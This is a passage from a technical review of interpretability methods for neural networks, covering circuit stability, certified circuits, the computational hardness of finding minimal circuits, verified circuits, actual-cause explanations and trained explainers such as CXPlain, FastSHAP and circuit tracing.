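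In the largest model, circuits for different word frequencies overlapped almost as much as circuits for the same frequency, with average Jaccard indices of 0.37 and 0.39. The low overlap between frequencies is therefore weak evidence that the model copies rare and common words in different ways. Connections that appeared for just one frequency also improved accuracy on the others, by 81% to 97% as much as on their own. In every model except the smallest, the connections shared by most frequencies alone recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

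Without the repeated searches, the researchers could easily have mistaken noise for specialisation. Keeping only the connections that appeared in most of the searches also raised accuracy by about five percentage points.

### Consistent or specific

Averaging over many prompts can hide differences between them. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, therefore extracted a separate circuit for every prompt. They tested five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters on six tasks, including addition, name completion and science questions, with 1,000 prompts per task. Each prompt's circuit was the 10% of components with the highest EAP-IG scores, and each task's circuit was the set of components that appeared in at least half of its prompts' circuits.

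Consistency was measured as the share of a prompt's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit. Specificity was measured by switching off a task's own circuit, then each of the other tasks' circuits, and comparing the drops in accuracy. If a task loses 40 points of accuracy without its own circuit and an average of 39 without another task's, the gap is one point.

| | Attention heads and MLP blocks | Single neurons |
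|---|---|---|
| Consistency (median) | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Specificity gap | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |

The circuits of heads and blocks were consistent largely because they contained parts required for every task. In one Llama model, all six circuits shared 17 components, 14 of them MLP blocks. Such a circuit could easily pass a bootstrap test without explaining anything specific to addition.

The neuron circuits were much more specific, but they covered very little of what happened on any one prompt. They could still pass a bootstrap test, because with 1,000 prompts, nearly the same neurons might exceed the 50% mark in every resample.

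Relevance patching gave the same contrast between components and neurons but selected different components from EAP-IG. The two methods' circuits of heads and blocks for the same task had an average Jaccard index of 0.23, lower than the 0.56 between EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks.

This kind of study needs only one set of scores per prompt. With ten gradient points, scoring takes 1.2 seconds per prompt in the 8-billion-parameter example, or 20 minutes for 1,000 prompts. A bootstrap can reuse the same scores.

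### Certified Circuits

The bootstrap shows how much a circuit changes under typical variation in the prompts. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, wanted a guarantee that covers even the worst choice of changes, up to a certain number. Their method works with any search algorithm:

1. Delete each example from the data set with probability p.
2. Run the search on the remaining examples and record which components it selects.
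3. Repeat steps 1 and 2 many times.
4. Include a component if the results show that the search selects it with probability above a threshold τ. Exclude it if the search leaves it out with probability above τ. Otherwise, make no decision, which in practice keeps the component out of the circuit.

The guarantee covers up to r changes to the data set, where each change adds, removes or replaces one example, and

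r = ⌊ log(1.5 − τ) / log p ⌋

The brackets mean rounding down. The formula holds because replacing r examples can change a run only if at least one of them survives the deletion. All r disappear with probability pʳ, so the probability of selecting a component can fall by at most 1 − pʳ. If it started above τ, it stays above one half as long as τ − (1 − pʳ) ≥ ½, or pʳ ≥ 1.5 − τ. With p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, the right side is 0.55, so one replacement satisfies the condition (0.6 > 0.55) but two don't (0.6² = 0.36).

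Anani and colleagues' proof covers only the majority vote, though they describe this as a guarantee that the circuit stays the same. In the example, a component that the search selects 96% of the time could drop to 56% after one change. It would still have a majority but be below τ, so repeating the whole procedure would leave it out.

The number of runs needed depends on the threshold τ and on how strongly the runs agree. For an image classifier with 3,840 components, 53 to 154 unanimous runs are enough for thresholds between 0.7 and 0.9. Anani and colleagues used 1,000 runs, for a guarantee with 99.9% confidence. Repeating the full search for one class of images took 1,007 seconds. Using stored scores for each image reduced this to 2.4 seconds, compared with 1 second for a single ordinary search.

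In the 8-billion-parameter example, suppose p is 0.6, so each run uses about 80 of the 200 prompts. A thousand runs take 3.6 hours by attribution patching and 38 days by exact patching. Reusing stored scores cuts these times to about 32 seconds and 2.3 hours. With ACDC, every run would need its own search.

Guaranteeing stability against more changes requires deleting more of the data. For GPT-2 Small, Anani and colleagues certified circuits against up to 59 changes by deleting each prompt with probability p = 0.99. With only 100 prompts per task, this left one prompt per run on average, and about 37% of random deletions would leave none. The circuits still did well. On completing a year, a circuit certified at this setting matched the full model's perfect accuracy with 1% of the connections, while the ordinary circuit needed 4%.

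The results for images are harder to interpret. On a set of unusually difficult photographs, the certified circuits were 94% accurate and the full model only 7%. The researchers tested each circuit only on images of its own class, so a circuit that answered "crocodile" to everything would get a perfect score for crocodiles. A circuit that succeeds where the model fails also does not faithfully explain the model.

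### What more samples cannot settle

Using more prompts reduces the error in the estimate of a head's average effect. Using more resamples or random deletions only makes the measurement of stability more precise. Several other kinds of uncertainty remain no matter how many samples a researcher takes.

The task may involve more than one mechanism. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, divided addition problems into 64 groups by the number of digits in each operand. In Gemma-2-2B, the importance of each connection varied between groups, and the groups formed about five clusters. Problems with a longer first number fell into a different cluster from those with a longer second number, and swapping the two lengths could change accuracy by more than 20 percentage points. A search over enough mixed prompts would converge on a stable average that might not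 describe any group well. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) points out that standard methods return one circuit per task without testing whether the model processes all the examples the same way.

The score that guides the search can also favour the wrong circuit. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of equally large circuits from four search methods. They used a common faithfulness score, which measures how closely a circuit's output probabilities match the full model's when signals from another prompt replace everything outside the circuit. In 13% to 24% of pairs, the circuit with the higher score gave the full model's answer less often on new prompts. Some disagreement is normal, because matching probabilities and matching answers are different goals. But in 96 of 100 selected cases, restoring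 some of the model's original signals reversed the ranking, so the replaced signals probably contributed. Repeating a search can produce the same wrong circuit every time if the score is misleading, or if attribution patching underestimates a head on every prompt.

Even perfect measurements may fit several explanations. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network was small enough that they could test every possible circuit, and they found 85 that computed XOR perfectly on their own. On average, each of these could be consistently interpreted as a set of logic gates in more than 500 ways.

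They also worked in the other direction, starting from two algorithms. One checks whether at least one of the inputs A and B is true and whether both are, then combines the results. The other checks for "A but not B" and "B but not A". They looked for places in the network where changing the activations had exactly the effects expected under each algorithm, and found 159 perfect matches, including some for each.

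More data can't distinguish between the explanations, because XOR has only four possible inputs and the explanations agree on all of them. The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, but only up to four tasks. Nobody can run the same exhaustive test on a language model, but Makou and colleagues' interchangeable circuits suggest that language models have the same problem.

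Any of the 85 circuits predicts the network's answers, which may be all a user needs, but someone who wants to know which algorithm the network uses needs stricter criteria.

### Stability is not a posterior

None of these methods gives a posterior over circuits. *Towards Automated Causal Discovery* (2024), which uses the bootstrap for causal graphs, explains that an arrow's percentage estimates how likely the method is to output the arrow, not how likely the arrow is to be real. The 99.9% in Certified Circuits likewise refers to the random deletions, not to whether a component belongs to the true mechanism.

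The two kinds of probability can still be close. *Data Analysis with Bayesian Networks* (2013) reports that features with high bootstrap confidence were seldom false. The bootstrap distribution of a single head's average effect over all prompts of a given kind also approximates a posterior with a very weak prior. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard call their set of resampled circuits a first approximation of a posterior over circuits and leave a proper Bayesian version to future work.

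A Bayesian version of this test would need a prior over circuits and a rule for calculating how probable the model's outputs are under each one. For the XOR network, a search that always breaks ties in the same way could return the same one of the 85 circuits in every resample, giving that circuit a bootstrap score of 100%. A posterior would instead give each circuit about 1.2% if all 85 were equally probable beforehand and only their answers counted as evidence.

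## Computing explanations with guarantees

The XOR network in the previous section was small enough for researchers to test every possible circuit. In larger networks, they have to accept whatever circuit their search finds, which may contain unnecessary parts or fail on inputs they didn't try. An exact explanation would avoid both problems. It could be the smallest circuit that reproduces a behaviour, the smallest set of input features that fixes the output, or a complete list of the input features that caused the output.

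Testing every circuit takes exponentially many runs, but a problem with exponentially many candidates can still have a fast algorithm. For example, a simple algorithm quickly finds the cheapest way to connect a set of towns by road, even though there are exponentially many ways to connect them. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) proved in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* that most of the questions researchers ask about circuits have no fast algorithm unless P = NP.

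### How hard is the smallest circuit?

The proofs concern multilayer perceptrons, which consist only of layers of neurons, like the MLP blocks in a language model. A sufficient circuit is a set of neurons that gives the same output as the full network when all the others are removed. The basic question is whether a network has a sufficient circuit of at most u neurons.

For a single input, this question is NP-complete, meaning that it is NP-hard and also in NP, the class of problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check quickly. Here, the check takes one run of the proposed circuit.

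When the circuit must agree with the network on all possible inputs, the question is Σ₂ᵖ-complete. The class Σ₂ᵖ covers problems of deciding whether some choice works against every possible challenge, and its complete problems are the hardest in the class. Here the choice is a circuit and the challenges are the inputs. Even checking one proposed circuit is a hard search problem, because it requires showing that the circuit agrees with the network on every input. A network with a hundred yes-or-no input features has about 1.3 × 10³⁰ possible inputs.

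A program can efficiently translate any NP-complete problem into the question of whether some combination of truth values satisfies a logical formula, and good solvers exist for that question. Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems probably have no efficient translation of this kind. Adolfi and colleagues think this difference helps explain why a circuit can match a model on every test input and then fail on new ones.

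They also classified many other questions. In the table, coNP is the counterpart of NP in which a computer can quickly check a counterexample, and "fast" means the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the network's size.

| Question | One input or a given set | All inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a sufficient circuit of at most u neurons? | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Does removing some set of at most u neurons change the output? | NP-complete | NP-hard |
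| Does patching some set of at most u neurons produce the target output? | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Does the output survive the removal of any k neurons from a given set? | coNP-complete | coNP-hard |
| Which neurons respond to one set of inputs but not to another? | fast | unknown |

The fourth question is manageable if the given set is small. Testing every subset of 20 suspected backup heads in the 8-billion-parameter example takes 11.7 hours, the same as for 20 prompt segments.

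### Hiding a clique in a network

To prove that a problem is NP-hard, mathematicians show that a fast method for it would also solve a problem they already know to be NP-hard. Adolfi and colleagues use the clique problem: given a list of who knows whom, are there k people who all know each other? They turn the list into a network with four layers:

1. One input neuron, set to 1.
2. One neuron for each person, which copies the input.
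3. One neuron for each pair of people who know each other, which is active only if both of their neurons are.
4. One output neuron, which is active only if at least k(k − 1)/2 of the pair neurons are.

Suppose k is 3. A circuit needs three pair neurons, and the neurons of everyone in those pairs, to activate the output. If three people all know each other, their pairs involve only those three people, and the circuit has 1 + 3 + 3 + 1 = 8 neurons. If no such trio exists, any three pairs involve at least four people, so the circuit needs at least nine neurons. A fast way to decide whether an eight-neuron circuit exists would therefore also decide whether a trio exists. Trios are easy to find by trying them all, but the construction works for any k, and nobody knows a fast way to decide whether k people all know each other when k can be large.

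Each of these networks has only four layers, one input and connection weights of 0 or 1, so the problem is hard even without great depth or complicated weights.

An algorithm that takes exponential time could still be practical if the exponential growth depended only on something that stays small, such as the number of layers or the size of the circuit. Adolfi and colleagues show that no such algorithm exists for either quantity, under an assumption somewhat stronger than P ≠ NP. Looking only for small circuits therefore doesn't make the search practical in general. Trying every set of ten heads among the 1,024 in the example would take 3.3 × 10²³ forward passes, or about 420 trillion years on one chip.

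Approximation doesn't help much either. Under standard assumptions, no fast algorithm can always get within a fixed number of neurons of the minimum, or as close to it in percentage terms as the user likes. Nor can a fast algorithm find the minimum with high probability. These results don't rule out a cruder guarantee, such as a circuit at most twice the minimum size. But Adolfi and colleagues do rule out such a guarantee for the related problem of finding the smallest set of neurons that overlaps with every sufficient circuit.

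If P equalled NP, every question in the table with a known hardness result for a single input would have a fast algorithm, and so would the basic question for all inputs. Whether P equals NP was still open in early December 2026.

### Quasi-minimal circuits

Adolfi and colleagues also propose a weaker goal that a computer can reach quickly. A quasi-minimal circuit reproduces the output and contains at least one known "breaking point", a neuron whose removal changes the output. The search works by repeated halving:

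1. Put the components in some order, such as from least to most important according to attribution patching.
2. Remove the first half and run the model.
3. If the output is still right, remove half of the remaining components as well. If it isn't, put back half of the ones just removed.
4. Continue halving until a single component separates a circuit that works from one that doesn't. That component is the breaking point.

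Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) describe a toy network in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* that makes a good test. It takes two yes-or-no inputs, x₁ and x₂, and combines the signals of six components by XOR. Component 1 outputs x₂, components 2 and 3 both output x₁, components 4 and 5 both output x₁ XOR x₂, and component 6 always outputs 0. Two equal signals cancel under XOR, so the network outputs x₂.

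Suppose the search removes components from 6 downwards. With 6, 5 and 4 removed, the output is still x₂. Removing 3 as well changes it to x₁ XOR x₂, which is wrong. The search stops after these two tests and returns components 1, 2 and 3, with 3 as the breaking point, although component 1 alone would have been enough.

The opposite order gives a worse result. Removing components 1, 2 and 3 gives the wrong output, and so does removing component 1 alone. The search therefore returns the whole network, with component 1 as the breaking point, which satisfies the definition but explains almost nothing.

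The search guarantees nothing about the other components, all of which could be unnecessary, but it is fast. For one prompt, it needs about 10 forward passes (0.4 seconds) for the example model's 1,024 heads and about 19 for all 458,752 neurons.

Adolfi and colleagues suggest that ACDC, which removes connections one at a time, works when it does because it is good at finding quasi-minimal circuits. It runs too quickly to solve the hard problems in general. That would explain why its circuits often contain unnecessary parts and why its performance varies so much between tasks.

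### Stronger kinds of minimality

Hadad and colleagues distinguish four guarantees, which they illustrate with the same toy network.

| Guarantee | Meaning | Example | Tests for n components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | removing one known component breaks the circuit | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | about log₂ n |
| Locally minimal | removing any single component breaks it | 1, 2, 3 | up to about n²/2 |
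| Subset-minimal | removing any group of components breaks it | 2, 4 | n, if the test is monotonic |
| Smallest | no working circuit has fewer components | 1 | exponentially many in the worst case |

If each test takes one forward pass, finding a locally minimal circuit of heads in the example takes up to 5.8 hours. If the test is also monotonic, finding a subset-minimal circuit takes 41 seconds.

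A test is monotonic if adding components to a circuit that passes never makes it fail. The test on the toy network is not monotonic, since component 1 passes alone but fails when component 2 is added. The same can happen in a language model, for example if a head lowers the score of the right answer.

Hadad and colleagues made the test monotonic by requiring the circuit to give the right output for every combination of values that the components outside it could take. Adding a component to the circuit then only restricts that component to values the test already allowed. The proof assumes that any mixture of values from different inputs could also occur on a single input, which is a strong condition because the activations in a network depend on one another.

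### Circuits with proofs

A circuit can meet such a requirement on sample inputs and still fail on inputs between them. Hadad and colleagues therefore use a verifier, a program that calculates bounds on a network's output over a whole region of inputs. They join the model and the circuit into one larger network with a shared input. The verifier tries to prove that the two outputs stay within a set tolerance of each other, however the pixels change within a small range. The search starts with the full network and goes through the components one at a time, removing each one only if the proof succeeds without it.

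The table compares this method with the same search using only sample images. The components are neurons for the digits and filters for the rest. A filter is a part of an image network that detects one pattern anywhere in the picture. The last column gives the share of circuits from the sampled search that stayed within the tolerance over the whole region. For the verified search, that share was always 100%.

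| Images | Components | Circuit size, sampled / verified | Time, sampled / verified | Sampled circuits that held up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runways | 8 | 5.8 / 6.8 | 0.01 seconds / 3 minutes | 9.5% |
| Digits | 31 | 12.6 / 15.8 | 0.31 seconds / 10 minutes | 19.2% |
| Traffic signs | 48 | 28.9 / 29.6 | 0.11 seconds / 17 minutes | 27.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 72 | 16.5 / 19.2 | 0.23 seconds / 50 minutes | 46.5% |

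The verified circuits were only slightly larger, so the main drawback is computing time. In a second experiment, the verification covered every value that the components outside the circuit could take in the region. This took between 3 and 90 minutes. Circuits found with ordinary patching, which fixes those components at zero or at their average, passed the same test only 33% to 63% of the time.

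These networks are tiny compared with the 8-billion-parameter model, which is more than 760,000 times as large as the 10,479-weight digit classifier. The verified searches in the table took roughly 20 to 40 seconds per component. At that speed, 1,024 heads would take 6 to 12 hours, but each proof would take far longer in a larger network. Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that verifiers can't yet handle state-of-the-art models, though they expect verifiers to improve. Their guarantee also applies to a fixed circuit, whereas the one from Anani and colleagues concerns changes to the data.

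### Worst cases and trained networks

The proofs describe the worst case, and a network that encodes a clique problem has little in common with one trained on text. Adolfi and colleagues reply that researchers know too little about trained networks to assume anything more favourable. They also argue that experimental results fit their theory, because existing search methods often return circuits that are unfaithful, too large or inconsistent with one another.

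That evidence is indirect because a search can fail for reasons other than the difficulty of the problem. Its estimates of the components' effects may be poor, or its faithfulness score may be misleading. Both happened in experiments described in earlier sections.

Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks might have a structure that makes circuits easier to find. A highly redundant network, for instance, would contain many sufficient circuits, so a search would be more likely to find one. But those circuits would be competing explanations of the same behaviour, like the 85 in the XOR network. Counting them would show how common they are, but Adolfi and colleagues proved that counting is intractable too.

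Hadad and colleagues provide some direct evidence from the digit classifier, where they looked for groups of up to three neurons whose removal breaks the full network. If the test is monotonic, every working circuit must contain at least one neuron from each such group, so it is at least as large as the smallest set that includes a member of every group. For example, if the network fails without C, and also fails when A and B are both missing, a working circuit needs C and either A or B, so it has at least two neurons.

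On 50 images, no circuit was smaller than its bound, and some circuits from the one-at-a-time search matched it. Those circuits were provably the smallest possible, so the search can be easy in a trained network even though the general problem is hard. But a network of 31 neurons has only about two billion possible circuits. In the 8-billion-parameter model, testing all 179 million groups of up to three heads on a single prompt would take 83 days, even without a verifier.

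The hardness results extend to circuits of individual neurons in a language model, because its MLP blocks are multilayer perceptrons, but they don't automatically apply to circuits made of whole attention heads.

### Finding every cause of a prediction

Exact methods can also explain an output in terms of the input. *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* (Strobel, Azeem and Leue, 2026) does this with a formal definition of actual causes by Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl. A set of features is an actual cause of an output if changing their values would have changed the output, possibly with some other features held at their actual values, and no smaller part of the set meets this condition. The method takes the causal graph of the features as given.

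In their example, a bank's network gives a loan applicant a risk score of 0.66, and scores of 0.5 or more count as high risk. The applicant has a high income, high expenses and negative cashflow, but no unsecured exposure and no guarantor. With low expenses, the score would have been 0.41, so high expenses are a cause of the high-risk rating.

Negative cashflow is also a cause. According to the graph, if the cashflow had been positive, this applicant would have had unsecured exposure and the score would have stayed high. But with positive cashflow and the exposure held at its actual value, the score falls below 0.5. The definition allows the exposure to be held fixed so that a side effect of changing the cashflow doesn't mask the cashflow's effect on the score.

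In each possible explanation, every feature is part of the cause, stays at its actual value or follows the graph. With n features there are up to 3ⁿ combinations, which is 243 for the five features in the loan example and 2.3 × 10¹³ for 28 features.

Strobel and colleagues reduce the work with branch and bound, which rules out many combinations at once. For each candidate cause, the program leaves the other features' roles open and calculates a range that must contain every possible score. If the whole range is at or above 0.5, the program discards the candidate. If the whole range is below 0.5, the candidate is a cause. Otherwise, the program considers both possible roles for one more feature and calculates a new range for each. For high income, the first range is 0.08 to 1.00. The program splits the problem by cashflow and then by expenses, finds that the applicant remains high risk in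 all four cases, and rejects high income alone as a cause.

The experiments tested the method on artificial causal graphs and a network with 480 hidden neurons, with nine runs for each size and a limit of 180 seconds per run. The table gives median times.

| Features | Branch and bound | Trying every combination |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3.6 seconds | 3.6 seconds |
| 20 | 5.8 seconds | 92 seconds |
| 28 | 34.5 seconds | no run finished |
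| 30 | 122 seconds, a third of runs unfinished | no run finished |
| 32 | one run in nine finished | no run finished |
| 34 | no run finished | no run finished |

Branch and bound finished every run up to 28 features, compared with 20 for exhaustive search. Its running time rose steeply soon after that, which is typical of methods that delay exponential growth without removing it. Limiting the search to causes of at most eight features let the program finish nearly every run up to 38 features and some at 56. However, the limited search misses larger causes, and only about 59% of the causes in the unrestricted searches were within the limit.

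The size of the network mattered much less. With ten features, going from 96 to 8,160 hidden neurons hardly changed the time. The method may still not work on a language model, because the calculated ranges tend to widen with every layer until they no longer rule anything out. A 1,000-token prompt also has far too many features, with up to 3¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations of roles.

The method could be practical for a language model if the features were a few yes-or-no concepts. Twelve concepts have 531,441 combinations of roles but only 4,096 combinations of values. The 8-billion-parameter model could process one 1,000-token text for each combination of values in under three minutes, and a program could then look up the answers instead of calculating ranges. With 20 concepts, this processing would take 11.7 hours. Somebody would also have to write the texts and supply a correct causal graph, and finding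 the most probable graph is NP-hard.

A complete list of causes can be a poor explanation. Strobel and colleagues applied their method to a network that flags households in a US food-assistance programme for review. It took a median of 4.6 seconds per household, but the median household had 23 causes. Ignoring the dependencies between features raised the median to 50, and about 15% of those causes were spurious according to the graph.

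### Relaxations that help

A sufficient reason is a set of input features that fixes the output whatever values the other features take. A contrastive reason is a set of features that can change the output if their values change. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) cites earlier proofs that finding the smallest sufficient reason is NP-hard for a decision tree and Σ₂ᵖ-hard for a neural network. Adolfi and colleagues showed that the problem is NP-hard even for networks with a single hidden layer.

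One relaxation is to require only that the output stays the same with, for example, 90% probability. This makes explanations shorter but not easier to find. For a decision tree, a fast algorithm can find a subset-minimal reason that guarantees the output, but finding one that only makes the output probable is NP-hard.

The probability that the model gives the same decision isn't monotonic, so fixing more features can lower it. Suppose a model approves anyone who has a guarantor or no debt, and an approved applicant has neither a guarantor nor debt. If both features vary at random, the model approves three cases out of four. Fixing "no guarantor" lowers this to two out of four, even though it is true of the applicant. An algorithm that drops features one at a time can therefore stop at a set that still contains unnecessary ones.

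Averaging over many inputs solves this problem. In the loan example, the probability that the model's answer stays the same, averaged over all applicants, is 62.5% if nothing is fixed and 75% if each applicant's guarantor status is fixed. Bassan and colleagues prove that fixing more features never lowers this average, so dropping features one at a time gives a subset-minimal reason for the model's general behaviour. With a fixed data set, this is fast for any model that runs quickly, including neural networks, but the same problem for a single output remains NP-hard.

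The smallest reason also becomes easier to approximate. If the features are independent, a simple algorithm finds a contrastive reason that is larger than the smallest one by at most a factor that grows logarithmically with the number of examples. For sufficient reasons, the factor also depends on how strongly the features interact. For a single output, no fast algorithm can guarantee any bounded factor unless P = NP.

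With a fixed data set, the program runs the model only once per prompt, which takes 400 seconds for 10,000 prompts in the 8-billion-parameter example. It then counts how often prompts that share the chosen features get the same answer. But when there are many features, few prompts match. About 27 evenly split yes-or-no features are usually enough to tell 10,000 prompts apart. Each prompt then matches only itself, so the average agreement reaches 100% no matter what the model has learned.

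Researchers can also avoid the search by scoring components instead of classifying each one as in or out of the circuit. Sun defines a circuit as a score for every connection, partly because the usual in-or-out circuits can change a lot with the threshold. This removes the need to find a smallest set, but the user gets thousands of scores instead of a short list.

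## Training an explainer in advance for real-time use

A bank clerk with a customer on the line can't wait minutes or days for an explanation, as a researcher can. Suppose the explanation has to arrive within 0.1 seconds of the model's answer. The 8-billion-parameter model in the example takes 0.04 seconds for a forward pass on a 1,000-token prompt, so there is time for two forward passes or one backward pass.

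### Which methods miss the deadline

The table shows how long several methods take after the model has answered, on one chip and then on as many chips as they can use. The times apply if the computer saved the intermediate results it computed while producing the answer, and they exclude communication between chips.

| Method | One chip | As many chips as useful |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 0.12 seconds | 0.08 seconds |
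| Removing each of 20 segments in turn | 0.8 seconds | 0.04 seconds |
| BayesSHAP, 768 runs in two batches | 31 seconds | 0.08 seconds |
| Patching all 1,024 heads | 41 seconds | 0.08 seconds |
| 1,024 SGLD steps | 123 seconds | 123 seconds |
| Building a concept graph | 1.2 to 7.3 hours | 4 to 22 minutes |

On one chip, every method in the table is too slow, although attribution patching comes close. Four meet the deadline with enough hardware, but SGLD and the concept graph can't, because their steps must run one after another. A score based only on the gradient takes one backward pass, or 0.08 seconds, but it has the same problem with saturation as attribution patching.

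*Causal Graph Neural Networks for Healthcare* reports that a causal graph network processed brain graphs with 116 regions in 32.8 milliseconds. That is the time the network took to make its own prediction from a graph it received as input, so it doesn't show that causal methods can explain a separate, far larger model with billions of weights as quickly. Such a model would also need a much larger graph, since there are 13,340 possible arrows between 116 regions and about 210 billion between the example model's 458,752 neurons. The same article lists the computation these networks require among the obstacles to using them in real time.

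### When training pays for itself

A trained explainer saves computation after

n = T / (c − c′)

explanations, where T is the chip time for preparing and training the explainer, c is the chip time for one explanation by the direct method, and c′ is the chip time for one explanation by the explainer. If c′ is larger than c, training never saves anything. A company might still train an explainer that never breaks even, because the formula counts chip time and not how long users wait.

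### CXPlain

An early method of this kind came from Schwab and Karlen (2019), in *CXPlain*. It trains a second model to predict how much each input feature contributed to the first model's accuracy:

1. Run the target model on a training input and record its error ε, measured against the correct answer.
2. Blank out feature i, run the model again and record the new error εᵢ. The feature's contribution is Δᵢ = εᵢ − ε.
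3. Divide each contribution by the total, ωᵢ = Δᵢ / ΣΔⱼ, so that the shares add up to 1.
4. Train the explainer to predict these shares from the input alone, by minimising the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true and predicted shares.

For instance, suppose the error is 0.2 on the full input and rises to 0.8 when the program removes feature A, 0.5 when it removes B and 0.3 when it removes C. The contributions are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, which already add up to 1. After training, the explainer can estimate these shares for a new input without knowing the correct answer or running the target model on altered copies of the input.

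Schwab and Karlen call the objective causal because it follows the economist Clive Granger's definition of causality. One variable causes another, by this definition, if it comes first and knowing it improves our prediction of the other, even when we already have all the other relevant information. Nobody can be sure of having all the relevant information with economic data, but when a model runs on deterministic hardware, the input comes before the output and nothing else affects the output.

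The shares measure a narrow kind of cause, which is how much each feature improved the model's accuracy. A word that pushes the model towards a wrong answer therefore gets a negative contribution, and the formula then no longer gives proper shares. Because the program removes features one at a time, it also misses words that can replace each other. Schwab and Karlen warn against inferring real-world causes from the scores.

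To estimate uncertainty, the method trains M explainers, each on a bootstrap sample of the training data. The median of their M scores is the estimate, and the range between two percentiles of those scores is the uncertainty interval.

The CXPlain paper tested the method on two image classifiers, one that distinguishes the digit 8 from 3 and one that distinguishes gorillas from zebras. It blanked out the pixels each explanation method ranked most important and measured how far the classifier's confidence fell. The best version of CXPlain was about as good as the best competitor on digits and better than LIME on photographs. It was also much faster than LIME and SHAP.

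On the digits, wider intervals tended to accompany larger errors in pixel rankings, even with only five explainers, and the relationship was stronger with 100. The intervals are therefore useful for spotting doubtful scores, but Schwab and Karlen didn't report how often a 90% interval contained the true value, so it is unclear whether they are calibrated. Explainers with the same design can also share an error, which produces a narrow interval around the wrong value.

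### Working out the break-even point

With N training inputs and p features, the first two steps take N(p + 1) runs of the target model. For 10,000 prompts of 20 segments, this is 210,000 runs, or 2.3 hours in the 8-billion-parameter example. If each explainer is a copy of the model, training takes 0.12 seconds per prompt per pass, so three passes through the prompts take another hour for each explainer. The last two columns show how many explanations are needed to make up for this upfront computation, compared with two direct methods.

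| | Preparation and training | Chip time per explanation | Removing 20 segments (0.8 seconds) | KernelSHAP, 1,000 runs (40 seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One explainer | 3.3 hours | 0.04 seconds | about 16,000 | 300 |
| Five explainers | 7.3 hours | 0.2 seconds | 44,000 | about 660 |

The choice of direct method changes the result more than fiftyfold. Both comparisons are approximate, because KernelSHAP's scores measure something different from CXPlain's, and removing the segments gives the same shares as CXPlain only if someone knows the correct answer.

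Five explainers of this size also miss the 0.1-second deadline unless they run on separate chips. Explainers with 1 billion parameters would take about 0.005 seconds each, so all five could run on one chip within the deadline. Only testing can show whether such small models could predict the larger one's behaviour well enough.

### FastSHAP

CXPlain's preparation becomes slow when there are many segments. With 1,000 of them, 10,000 training prompts take 10 million runs, or 4.6 days. FastSHAP, which Neil Jethani and colleagues introduced in 2021, avoids removing every segment from every prompt. It trains an explainer to minimise

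E[ ( v(S) − v(∅) − Σ φ̂ᵢ(x) )² ], where the inner sum runs over the segments i in S

Here v(S) is again the model's output when only the segments in S remain, and φ̂ᵢ(x) is the explainer's score for segment i of prompt x. The program draws the subsets with KernelSHAP's weights. FastSHAP trains one network to solve this regression for all prompts, whereas KernelSHAP solves it separately for each one. Training therefore doesn't require finished Shapley values, and a few subsets per prompt can be enough. With 32 subsets for each of 10,000 prompts, preparation takes 3.6 hours regardless of the number of segments, although longer prompts may need more training data for the same accuracy.

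True Shapley values add up to the difference between the output for the full prompt and the output for the empty one. *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* explains that FastSHAP meets this condition by shifting the explainer's scores. If the outputs are 0.9 and 0.1 but the scores for 20 segments add up to only 0.7, FastSHAP adds 0.005 to each score. This corrects the total, but the individual scores can still be inaccurate and in the wrong order.

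For text classifiers, *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) describes a second model that predicts every word's Shapley value directly. Estimating these values by sampling took an average of 3.47 seconds per text on one chip, more than 150 times as long as a forward pass of BERT, the model being explained. So an explainer of about BERT's size could be roughly 150 times faster than sampling. The gap widens for longer texts, because sampling then needs more altered copies of the text.

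Running the model more times makes KernelSHAP's scores more precise, but running FastSHAP's trained explainer again on the same input returns the same scores. FastSHAP also doesn't produce uncertainty intervals on its own. An ensemble of explainers could supply them, but they would have the same weaknesses as CXPlain's intervals.

### Circuit tracing

Feature scores don't show what happens between the prompt and the answer. In circuit tracing, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) train a more readable replacement for parts of the model and then draw a causal graph for each prompt.

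The replacement is a cross-layer transcoder, a network that learns to imitate the outputs of all the MLP blocks. It has far more units than the blocks have neurons, but training keeps nearly all of them at zero on any given token. The active units, called features, are often easier to interpret than neurons. One might respond to names of capital cities. Each feature reads from one layer and can write to every later one.

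For one prompt, the program proceeds as follows:

1. Run the original model and record the attention weights, the factors that rescale activations, and the active features.
2. Replace the MLP blocks with the transcoder, and add an error term wherever its output differs from theirs. The final output is then exactly the original one.
3. Hold the attention weights, the rescaling factors and the error terms constant. Each feature's input is now a sum of contributions from earlier features, tokens and error terms.
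4. Label the arrow from feature s to feature t with aₛ × wₛₜ, where aₛ is the activation of s and wₛₜ is the total strength of the paths from s to t.
5. Remove the features and arrows that contribute little to the answer.

Training the transcoder takes a lot of computation. With 32,768 features for each of the example model's 32 layers, the transcoder has about 75 billion parameters, nine times as many as the model, mostly because each feature has a separate set of output weights for every layer it writes to. At six operations per parameter per token, training it on a billion tokens takes about 13 chip-days, though skipping inactive features can greatly reduce this.

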